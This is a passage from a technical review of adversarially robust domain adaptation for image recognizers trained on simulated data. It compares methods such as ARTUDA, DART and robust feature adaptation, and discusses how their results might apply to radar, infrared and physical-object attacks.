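An obvious remedy is to combine DANN with adversarial training on the labelled renderings. *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lo and Patel, 2022) compared this with several ways of attacking the photographs. Both training and testing used FGSM at 3/255.

| Images attacked in training | Clean accuracy on photographs | Accuracy under FGSM |
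|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 21.2% |
| Renderings, using their labels | 62.9% | 27.1% |
| Photographs, using guessed labels | 33.1% | 27.1% |
| Photographs, using the network's own outputs | 67.1% | 35.0% |
| As above, with unaltered photographs added | 73.0% | 39.4% |
| As above, with attacked renderings added | 61.3% | 41.6% |

Attacking the renderings during training lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 6. The training loss in that row penalises wrong answers on attacked renderings and differences between their features and those of unaltered photographs. Neither term uses attacked photographs, so small changes to a photograph can still change the network's output sharply.

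When training already included attacked photographs, adding attacked renderings raised robust accuracy by 2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points (last two rows). Robustness on the renderings was therefore a poor substitute for robustness on the photographs and added little to it.

FGSM is too weak for these figures to count as robust accuracy. In tests by Awais and colleagues, an undefended network scored 41.2 percent under FGSM, 11.8 percent under 10-step PGD and 3.1 percent under 100-step PGD. Lo and Patel also compared their methods using stronger attacks, with three-step PGD in training and 20-step PGD in testing. The network trained on attacked renderings fell from 60.5 percent clean accuracy to 13.3 percent under attack, a retention of 22 percent. Their final method, which attacks photographs, fell from 65.5 to 40.7 percent, a retention of 62 percent. The gap between the two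 was wider than under FGSM.

### Borrowing robustness from another network

Awais and colleagues started with networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet, whose labeled photographs show other objects and scenes. They generated no attacks during adaptation.

The simplest version uses such a network as DANN's feature extractor. It reached 65.8 percent clean accuracy on VisDA photographs and 38.2 percent under 20-step PGD. When the group fine-tuned the robust network on renderings alone, without DANN, it reached only 25.7 and 6.6 percent. Fine-tuning on renderings seems to destroy much of the robustness a network learned from photographs, while adapting it with unlabelled photographs seems to preserve more.

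Their full method, robust feature adaptation, adds robust "teacher" networks that guide the network during adaptation:

1. Draw a batch of b images containing both renderings and photographs.
2. Pick one of four robust teachers at random and compute its features for every image in the batch.
3. Calculate how similar each image's features are to those of every other image. This gives a b by b table, G_T.
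4. Build the same table, G_S, from the features of the network in training.
5. Update the network to reduce the difference between the tables, along with the usual classification and adaptation losses.

For each layer that the method compares, the extra loss is

L = (1/b²) ‖G_T − G_S‖²

where the double bars denote the square root of the summed squared entries. The network does not have to copy the teacher's features, only which images the teacher treats as alike. This matters because the teacher and the network may have learned their features in a different order. Replacing this loss with a direct squared difference between features cut DANN's robust accuracy from 34.1 to 1.5 percent.

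The results depend on the adaptation method. With DANN, the full method reached 65.3 percent clean accuracy and 34.1 percent robust accuracy, slightly worse than just starting from a robust network. With MDD, it reached 72.9 and 47.7 percent, compared with 67.7 and 39.5 percent for just starting from a robust network. Its clean accuracy with MDD was no lower than without any defense.

The teachers raised the student network's robust accuracy only from 4.0 to 7.6 percent when the student had ordinary pretraining, but it reached 40.6 percent with the same teachers when its pretraining had included mild attacks. Most of the robustness therefore depends on a large set of labeled real images for pretraining, although these need not show the objects the recognizer will have to identify.

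### Attacking photographs without labels

ARTUDA, the final method of Lo and Patel, needs no robust network to start from. In place of a label, it uses the network's own output for the unaltered photograph:

1. Compute the network's class probabilities for a photograph and hold them fixed.
2. Use PGD to find a change within the budget that moves the probabilities as far as possible from those values.
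3. Update the network to bring the two sets of probabilities back together.
4. In the same update, train the network to classify unaltered renderings correctly, and to give both the unaltered and the attacked photographs features like those of the renderings.

The score under FGSM depends heavily on how the distance between the network's outputs is measured. The early version in the table scored 35.0 percent with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It scored only 15.8 percent, lower than with no defense, when the distance was the sum of absolute differences between the network's raw outputs.

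This kind of training rewards stable answers whether or not they are correct. If the network mistakes a photographed bus for a truck, ARTUDA trains it to keep predicting "truck" under attack. Better recognition of unaltered photographs should therefore improve robustness too, and the table supports this. Adding unaltered photographs to the adaptation step raised clean accuracy by 6 points and accuracy under attack by 4.

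### Guessing the labels

Another approach uses an adapted network to predict a label for each photograph, then runs ordinary adversarial training as if these pseudo-labels were correct. SRoUDA (Zhu et al., 2023) alternates between two networks. One trains on attacked photographs with pseudo-labels. The other supplies the pseudo-labels, and a further training step keeps adjusting it according to how those labels affect the first network.

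Published results differ on how well plain guessing works. In the table above, adversarial training with DANN's guesses gave only 33.1 percent clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues also used DANN's guesses, but their network reached 69.6 percent clean accuracy and 57.5 percent under AutoAttack. Several differences could explain the gap. Their network started from the adapted DANN and trained only on photographs, while Lo and Patel combined the guesses with the losses for renderings and adaptation. The attacks and budgets also differed.

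In the second result, which the paper's tables list as adversarial training on the target domain, the network learned from DANN's fixed predictions rather than true labels. Judging by DANN's accuracy on test photographs, about a third of those predictions were probably wrong. The tables therefore do not show how robust a network could become with correctly labeled photographs.

### DART: training on everything at once

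Wang and colleagues designed DART to reduce the terms in their bound on adversarial loss. It minimizes

L(renderings, labels) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ λ₁ · div(renderings, photographs + δ) + λ₂ · L(photographs + δ, guessed labels) ]

The attack makes the photographs look less like renderings to the network and pushes the network's predictions away from the guessed labels. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two aims. ARTUDA's attack does not use the difference between renderings and photographs.

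Training starts from an ordinary DANN, which predicts the initial labels for the unlabelled images. At regular intervals, the trainer checks the new network's clean accuracy on the target domain. If it has improved, the new network takes over predicting the labels.

The table gives results for the main methods at 2/255. The first three numeric columns are for photographs under AutoAttack, after training with labeled renderings. The last column covers both directions and gives retention under 20-step PGD, calculated from average accuracies, first on test images from the labeled domain and then on test images from the unlabeled one.

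| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retention | Retention, labeled → unlabeled domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, no defense | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 2% → 1% |
| Adversarial training on renderings, plus adaptation | 48.0% | 18.5% | 39% | 82% → 64% |
| ARTUDA | 45.2% | 31.9% | 71% | 39% → 81% |
| SRoUDA | 48.2% | 30.8% | 64% | 56% → 82% |
| Adversarial training on photographs, guessed labels | 69.6% | 57.5% | 83% | 76% → 90% |
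| DART | 69.5% | 57.5% | 83% | 48% → 91% |

Among the defended networks, only the one trained with attacks on labeled images alone lost proportionally more robust accuracy than clean accuracy on the new domain. Averaged over both transfer directions, its clean accuracy fell from 82.8 to 57.2 percent, a relative drop of 31 percent, while its robust accuracy fell from 68.0 to 36.7 percent, a relative drop of 46 percent. The other four were trained with attacks on unlabeled images, and they kept a larger share of their clean accuracy under attack on the new domain than on the labeled one.

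A developer who tested only on renderings could choose the wrong method. Of the eleven variants that Wang and colleagues tested, adversarial training plus adaptation had the highest robust accuracy on the labeled domain, but on the new domain it scored lower than every method trained with attacks on the unlabeled images.

DART can also attack the renderings during training with little loss of accuracy. This version reached 69.0 percent clean accuracy and 56.9 percent robust accuracy on photographs. Averaged over both directions, robust accuracy on the labeled domain rose from 38.6 to 64.3 percent. Lo and Patel had found that attacking both kinds of image reduced clean accuracy much more.

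DART did no better than plain adversarial training with fixed guessed labels when transferring from renderings to photographs. In the reverse direction, its robust accuracy was 85.1 percent, against 81.7 percent for the plain method. DART had the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 35 of the 46 domain pairs. On the pair that goes from program-drawn digits to handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, a version of DART with fixed guessed labels reached 65.6 percent clean and 55.5 percent robust accuracy. Updating the labels during training raised these to 75.2 and 66.5 percent.

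The evaluation is stronger than most in this area. Besides running AutoAttack, Wang and colleagues checked that very large perturbations reduced accuracy to zero and that using more than 20 PGD steps barely strengthened the attack. But the perturbation budget of 2/255 is small. When they raised it to 8/255 on the photographs-to-paintings task, DART's clean accuracy fell from 85.2 to 52.8 percent and its accuracy under PGD fell from 58.0 to 28.1 percent. On an easier digit task, clean accuracy did not change and robust accuracy fell by only 6 points.

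DART also relied on the labeled photographs that the group used to choose training settings, because it used them to determine when to update its guesses. On VisDA, this set was a tenth of the photographs, about 5,500. The group notes that these results are an upper bound on what the methods can achieve without such a set. A developer with 5,500 labeled images from the real sensor would probably train on them.

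### Separating adaptation from defense

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* that adaptation and adversarial training interfere with each other when one network does both. Training the network to make its predictions on attacked photographs match those on clean ones can pull the clean predictions toward the wrong class. Without true labels to correct them, these errors can build up.

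Their solution is to do the two jobs in sequence. They first train an ordinary adapted network and freeze it. A second network then learns to reproduce the frozen network's answers to unaltered photographs, both when it sees the same photographs and when it sees attacked versions. Photographs on which the frozen network is unsure count for less. (The group calls this method DART too, but it is unrelated to the DART of Wang and colleagues.)

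Their error bound shows what the second network can hope for. The sum of its errors on clean and attacked photographs is at most

disagreement with the frozen network on attacked photographs + disagreement on clean photographs + 2 × the frozen network's error

If the second network matched the frozen one's predictions perfectly, even under attack, both disagreements would be zero and its robust accuracy would equal the frozen network's clean accuracy. A better adapted frozen network therefore raises the limit on robustness.

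On VisDA, the two-step method started with an adapted network with 79.0 percent clean accuracy and produced a second network with 77.0 percent clean accuracy and 76.9 percent accuracy under attack. Conventional adversarial training of the same model gave only 62.5 percent clean accuracy.

The robust figure is far less reliable, because the attack was weak. The undefended network still scored 48.6 percent under it, whereas Awais and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network with the same adaptation method to zero. The stated budget was 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, so the attack should have done more damage. In one test on office objects, the defended network scored higher under attack (94.7 percent) than without it (94.1 percent), which would not happen with a sound attack. The group also tested on the same photographs it had used, without labels, for training.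 Near-complete retention of accuracy in these conditions is weak evidence that the network would withstand AutoAttack on new photographs.

### Starting from a model that has seen more of the world

In *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Desale, Mishra and Sinha (2026) start from CLIP, the image-and-caption model described earlier, and keep almost all of its image network frozen. They train the network's last layer and a small classifier on clean and attacked renderings, then add photographs with guessed labels. At first they accept only guesses with a confidence above 85 percent. They lower the threshold in later rounds, but never below 70 percent.

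The second stage is, in practice, another form of training on guessed labels. The paper calls it "reinforcement-inspired", but despite the title, it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

The method reached 69.5 percent clean accuracy on VisDA photographs and 53.6 percent under 20-step PGD, so it retained 77 percent of its clean accuracy under attack. A separate test on two tasks with drawings and product pictures helps explain how the second stage works. Training on attacked source images alone gave 56.8 percent clean and 48.9 percent robust accuracy. Adding the unlabeled images raised these to 68.4 and 59.2 percent, but the share of clean accuracy retained stayed at about 86 percent. In that test, the unlabeled images mainly improved recognition, and robust accuracy rose with it.

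It is unclear whether this method beats the earlier ones, because the papers report very different results for the same baselines. For ARTUDA, the original paper reports 65.5 percent clean accuracy on VisDA photographs and 40.7 percent under 20-step PGD at 3/255. Wang and colleagues measured 45.2 and 32.5 percent for ARTUDA at the smaller budget of 2/255, and Desale and colleagues report 54.9 and 42.7 percent. For DART, the original paper reports 69.5 and 58.0 percent, while Desale and colleagues report 65.6 and 51.2 percent.

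The perturbation budget in the newest comparison is also unclear. The table of VisDA results gives 8/255, but the introduction says the gains were measured at 2/255. If 8/255 were right, ARTUDA would have scored 10 points higher than Wang and colleagues' method under a budget four times as large.

The DART comparison may understate what older methods such as ARTUDA and SRoUDA can do. Batch normalization rescales a network's features using the average and spread of the current batch. Lo and Patel found that putting renderings, photographs and attacked photographs in the same batch raised accuracy under FGSM from 35.5 to 41.4 percent compared with keeping them apart. Wang and colleagues froze the batch normalization layers for every method, which would remove that benefit and may have hurt ARTUDA. To compare all methods fairly on the same kind of data, they also left out the image alterations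 designed for SRoUDA.

### What would carry over to radar

All five studies tested ordinary pictures, so their results apply to radar only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a developer has measured images of the right vehicles and lacks only the labels. An experimenter could test this case directly with SAMPLE by taking the measured counterparts of the usual training images, hiding their labels, and using them for DART or for plain adversarial training with guessed labels. Including this test in the experiment proposed earlier would show how much robustness unlabeled measured images add.

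Radar might be easier than VisDA in one respect. DANN classified about two thirds of the VisDA photographs correctly, while the best simulation-trained recognizers already classify almost 88 percent of measured MSTAR images correctly. More accurate predicted labels should help every method that relies on them.

The remaining errors could still do harm because they are not random. The network that Camus and colleagues trained on images from two simulators misclassified a fifth of the measured T-72s as T-62s. Adversarial training on those predictions would teach a recognizer to keep classifying these T-72s as T-62s however an attacker altered the images. A confidence threshold would not remove these errors if the network was confident in them.

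Choosing the method's settings is another problem. Inkawhich and colleagues found that about 40 labeled measured images are enough to remove most of the drop in clean accuracy on SAMPLE. If a radar experiment used that many labels to tune an "unsupervised" method, the comparison would be misleading, since the developer could have trained on them instead. The settings would have to come from simulated images or a criterion that needs no labels.

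Field data would also include many images of objects outside the known classes, whereas every VisDA photograph shows one of its twelve known classes. A radar that surveys a large area records mostly trees, buildings and civilian vehicles, and the developer may not know whether any target is among them. DANN would then make the features of simulated tanks resemble those of measured trucks, and a network that must assign a label to every image would label some of the trucks as tanks.

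There may be no measured images of a foreign vehicle, even unlabelled ones. Images of other vehicles from the same sensor could still be useful, because ARTUDA's consistency loss does not use class labels. Training on them could help a network make stable predictions despite the sensor's real noise and clutter. However, the network could not learn from these images how the missing vehicle reflects radar, so an attack that alters that vehicle's signature might still succeed.

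Transferring robustness from teacher models may suit this case better. Awais and colleagues used teachers trained on labeled photographs of other things, and a radar group could train similar teachers on vehicles for which it has measured images. To test this, the group could withhold one MSTAR vehicle's measured images from all training, supply that vehicle only as simulated images, and attack the finished recognizer on the withheld images.

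## Infrared, aerial and physical-object tests

Developers of recognizers for infrared images and drone footage also train on simulated images because measured ones are scarce. Most of their studies report performance on measured images without an attack. One study attacked measured infrared images, but its training images were altered photographs, not simulations of heat.

### Heat, weather and contrast

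A vehicle's infrared signature changes with engine use, sunlight and weather even when its shape and position stay the same. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) worked with a public US Army collection of infrared videos of eight vehicles at 1 to 2 kilometers. They used only the night images because sunlight would have complicated the rendering. Their network still mistook the hot engine panel of a ZSU-23-4 for the exhaust of a BTR-70, and it made the same mistake with the warm hood of a civilian SUV.

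Hot spots weaken the argument that adversarial training steers a network toward features that simulated and measured images share. A hot exhaust is too bright for a small perturbation to remove, so adversarial training gives the network little reason to ignore it. But the exhaust fades when the engine cools, without any attacker. Mital and colleagues had some success with making the simulation less realistic. They darkened the engine of the simulated ZSU-23-4, and the network's detection score rose from 94.6 to 95.7 percent. (The score, mean average precision or mAP, rewards a network for finding each vehicle and naming it correctly.)

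Other groups vary the temperatures. *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues, 2020) uses ten simulated ships, each with nine sets of surface temperatures. *Synthetically generated image dataset for military relevant machine learning experiments* (Vanstone, 2023) describes desertSim, a dataset of more than 47,000 simulated infrared images of armored vehicles in different engine states and at different times of day.

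Simulated and real infrared images can also differ in how temperature maps to gray level. Many infrared cameras use automatic gain control, which stretches whatever range of brightness a scene contains over the 256 gray levels of the output image. The physical change that a fixed pixel budget allows then depends on the scene, as it does with radar images that are each stretched to fill the same range. Westlake and colleagues simulated a camera with a constant range of 0 to 100 °C. If its images have 256 levels and brightness rises evenly with temperature, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 3 °C. If a real camera stretches a scene spanning only 20 °C over the same levels, the same budget allows about 0.6 °C.

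An evaluator could avoid this by setting the budget in degrees, or in raw sensor readings before gain control, but public datasets often lack the data needed to do so. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) used six public infrared datasets, all of which supplied only processed 8-bit images. The largest difference they measured between real and synthetic images was in how unevenly the images used the available gray levels, which is consistent with gain control. The real datasets also differed substantially from one another because they came from different cameras, so part of the loss from simulated to measured images would probably also appear between two real sensors.

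In sonar, the way echoes are processed can change the size of the gap between simulated and measured performance. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024), in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, trained a classifier to tell simulated echoes of two dummy munitions from measured clutter. It did only slightly worse on the measured dummies than on simulated ones when given spatial images, but much worse when given plots of echo strength by frequency and angle, although the simulator and the objects were the same.

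### How well simulated infrared training works without an attack

Westlake and colleagues trained a detector on their simulated ships and tested it on a real infrared video of one frigate near a cluttered coast. The F-score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of ships found, peaked at 0.42, compared with about 0.95 on the simulated training images. The test ignored whether the detector named the ship correctly, so the low score reflects difficulty finding the frigate.

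Adding 8,343 ordinary photographs of ships from the internet raised the score only to 0.50. When the group imitated infrared by converting the photographs to grayscale-like images with randomly altered brightness, the score rose to 0.96. The 0.96 score depended on those photographs, although Heslinga and colleagues later cited the study as a success for training on synthetic imagery alone.

Liiv and colleagues found a similar limit with small drones. They made 20,000 training images by placing rendered drones on backgrounds from an image generator. Two of the three types of detector they tested did worse when trained on these images than when trained on 100 real infrared images. The third type learned almost nothing from the 100 real images. Training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterward worked better than using either set by itself, and the best detector trained this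 way on drones alone reached an mAP of 0.713.

Simulated images can also fill in missing viewpoints. Mital and colleagues trained a detector on 9,000 real images of vehicles from the front and rear, then tested it on side views. Adding 9,000 simulated images that included side views raised the detection score from 90.0 to 94.6 percent, and further changes to two of the 3D models raised it to 96.1 percent.

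None of these groups attacked the measured images, so their results concern only performance on unaltered images.

### An attack on measured infrared images

*Study of Adversarial Machine Learning with Infrared Examples for Surveillance Applications* (Edwards and Rawat, 2020) comes closest to the measurement missing for radar. Edwards and Rawat made "simulated" infrared images by converting CIFAR-10 photographs to grayscale, adjusting the contrast and blurring them. They trained a small network and a ResNet on these images, retrained both with PGD adversarial training, and tested them on measured infrared images of ships from the public VAIS dataset. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs before and after adversarial training, and the change in accuracy on the ship images.

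| Network | Test images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Altered photographs | 49% → 60% | 11% → 46% |
| ResNet | Altered photographs | 76% → 83% | 12% → 69% |
| Small network | Measured ships | Up 11 points | Up 40 points |
| ResNet | Measured ships | Up 6 points | Up 58 points |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack about as much on the measured images as on the altered photographs. A 58-point gain on the measured images means the ResNet classified at least 58 percent of the attacked ships correctly after training, at most 11 points below its 69 percent on the altered photographs. The small network's accuracy under attack was at most 6 points lower on the measured images than on the altered photographs.

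The attack was probably weak, which would make this result look better for transfer than it should. On ordinary color CIFAR-10 photographs, Edwards and Rawat report 94.6 percent clean accuracy and 85.7 percent under attack for an adversarially trained ResNet. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached only 45.8 percent under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Edwards and Rawat do not state their budget, which may have been much smaller. It is also unclear whether they computed new perturbations after retraining. Perturbations made for the original network would be much easier for the retrained network to resist than new ones.

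Another problem is that the correct answer was presumably "ship" for every test image, since CIFAR-10 has a single class for ships and VAIS contains only ships. As with the cars in VisDA, a network could raise its accuracy just by predicting "ship" more often, with or without an attack.

Even with a stronger attack and a better test set, the experiment would provide little evidence about simulators, because its training images were photographs of real ships. They lacked the heat distribution that distinguishes an infrared image from a gray photograph, but they also had no errors from a 3D model.

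Researchers could run a more relevant test with existing data. Perez, Vanstone and colleagues (2023), in *Generating synthetic IR imagery*, trained networks on simulated infrared images and tested them on the US Army collection that Mital and colleagues used. They matched the general thermal conditions of the real recordings without trying to reproduce individual images. Vanstone designed desertSim for the same kind of experiment, with simulated training images and a public set of real test images. To measure the robust drop, researchers would need to add adversarial training and attack both the real images and held-out simulated images. Unlike SAMPLE, these datasets do not pair each measured image with a simulated one, so the comparison would be less precise.

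### Military vehicles in ordinary photographs and drone images

The visible-light results without an attack follow the same pattern. Heslinga and colleagues rendered 800 images of each of 15 kinds of military vehicle and tested detectors on 449 real photographs. Training on the renderings alone gave an mAP of 0.338. Adding two real photographs of each vehicle raised it to 0.559, and adding 24 raised it to 0.762. In a simpler task with four vehicles, reducing any one kind of variation in the renderings, such as backgrounds, textures or viewing angles, lowered the score.

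The group also plotted the internal features of the detector that scored 0.762. Simulated and real images formed clearly separate clusters, yet the detector worked well on the real ones. A network can therefore represent simulated and real images differently and still learn class boundaries that work for both, which illustrates why theoretical bounds based on telling two domains apart are so loose.

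Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024), in *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, studied tanks seen from drones. They had 508 real training images, mostly from the war in Ukraine, plus 1,254 frames from a game engine and 810 images generated with Stable Diffusion. Neither synthetic set worked well alone. Mixing one of them with the real images gave an mAP of 0.700 to 0.719 on 183 real test images, an improvement of about 10 percent over real images alone.

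Training on synthetic images and then real ones worked nearly as well as mixing them, but the reverse order brought no significant improvement. Felter and colleagues suggest that the later synthetic images distort what the network has learned about real tanks. Awais and colleagues saw something similar under attack, when fine-tuning on renderings seemed to destroy the robustness a network had learned from photographs. An aerial recognizer might therefore lose robustness learned from real images if it is later trained on simulated ones, but Felter and colleagues included no attacks and so did not test this.

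### When the disturbance is a real object

In the tests so far, a computer adds the perturbation directly to a finished image, so the attack is exactly what the evaluator intended. A physical attack puts something in the scene, such as a patterned surface or a source of heat. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) cites demonstrations in which heat-emitting objects and specially patterned clothing fooled infrared detectors. It also notes that adversarial training for detectors has focused on color images and ignored the physics of infrared.

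A defense against physical objects usually has to learn from simulated ones, so its robustness depends on whether the simulated scene resembles what the sensor records and whether the simulated object affects the image as the real one does. A defense could resist pixel changes equally well on simulated and measured images and still fail in the field because the real object looks different from the simulated one.

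*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of objects with adversarial surface patterns in simulation and reality. A robot with a camera on its wrist had to reach for a target while one of these objects stood nearby. The table shows how often the robot failed to reach the target in two settings.

| Setting and object | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | Difference |
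|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 80.6% | 73.3% | 7 points |
| A, cylinder | 84.6% | 76.7% | 8 points |
| B, cube | 83.0% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| B, cylinder | 85.4% | 63.3% | 22 points |

The objects were less effective in reality, which Lee and colleagues attribute to differences in lighting, shadows and print quality. Each real-world figure comes from 30 trials, so it is uncertain by about 16 to 18 points either way. When the results for the two objects are combined, the difference in setting A could still be due to chance, but the difference in setting B is too large for that.

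The simulator also predicted the size of the effect poorly. It gave nearly the same failure rate in both settings, while the real robot failed in 75 percent of trials in setting A and 62 percent in setting B. The cylinder was more effective than the cube in both simulation and reality, but the difference in each real setting was a single trial, so the experiment cannot establish whether a simulator ranks objects correctly.

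Real failure rates may also include mistakes the robot would have made without the adversarial object, whereas the simulated tests used only starting positions from which the undisturbed robot could succeed. The rate at which the robot went to the adversarial object instead of the target is less likely to include such mistakes. That rate fell by 3 to 12 points in setting A and by 22 to 23 points in setting B, so such mistakes do not explain the pattern.

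A real disturbance can also be stronger than its simulation. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) compared real near-infrared light on traffic signs with a digital imitation. The imitation fooled the recognizer in 88 to 94 percent of cases, and the real light in all of them. The paper calls its imitation a "worst-case" version of reality, but it is the worst case for the attacker, so a defender who relied on it would overestimate the recognizer's robustness.

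Simulation can overstate or understate the danger, so a defender cannot correct for the error by assuming that it always overstates it. Neither comparison tested a defense, so neither shows how much of a defense's benefit in simulation would remain in reality. A defense might look better in reality only because the real object was a weaker attack. An evaluator would need to test defended and undefended recognizers against the same real objects to rule this out.

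Evaluators could separate the two sources of error by digitally inserting the simulated object into measured images and comparing the results with those for fully simulated scenes and for real objects. In a hypothetical example, a defended recognizer is right 70 percent of the time in full simulation, 62 percent with the simulated object in measured images, and 35 percent with the real object. About 8 points of the loss would then come from the change of images and 27 from the unrealistic object. Better simulation of the sensor would do little for such a defense. The defense would need training against a more realistic version of the object.

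The number of real trials limits how small a benefit such a test can detect. If an attack succeeds about half the time, 30 trials with a defense and 30 without can distinguish a benefit from chance only if the benefit is about 25 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point benefit would require roughly 190 trials of each.
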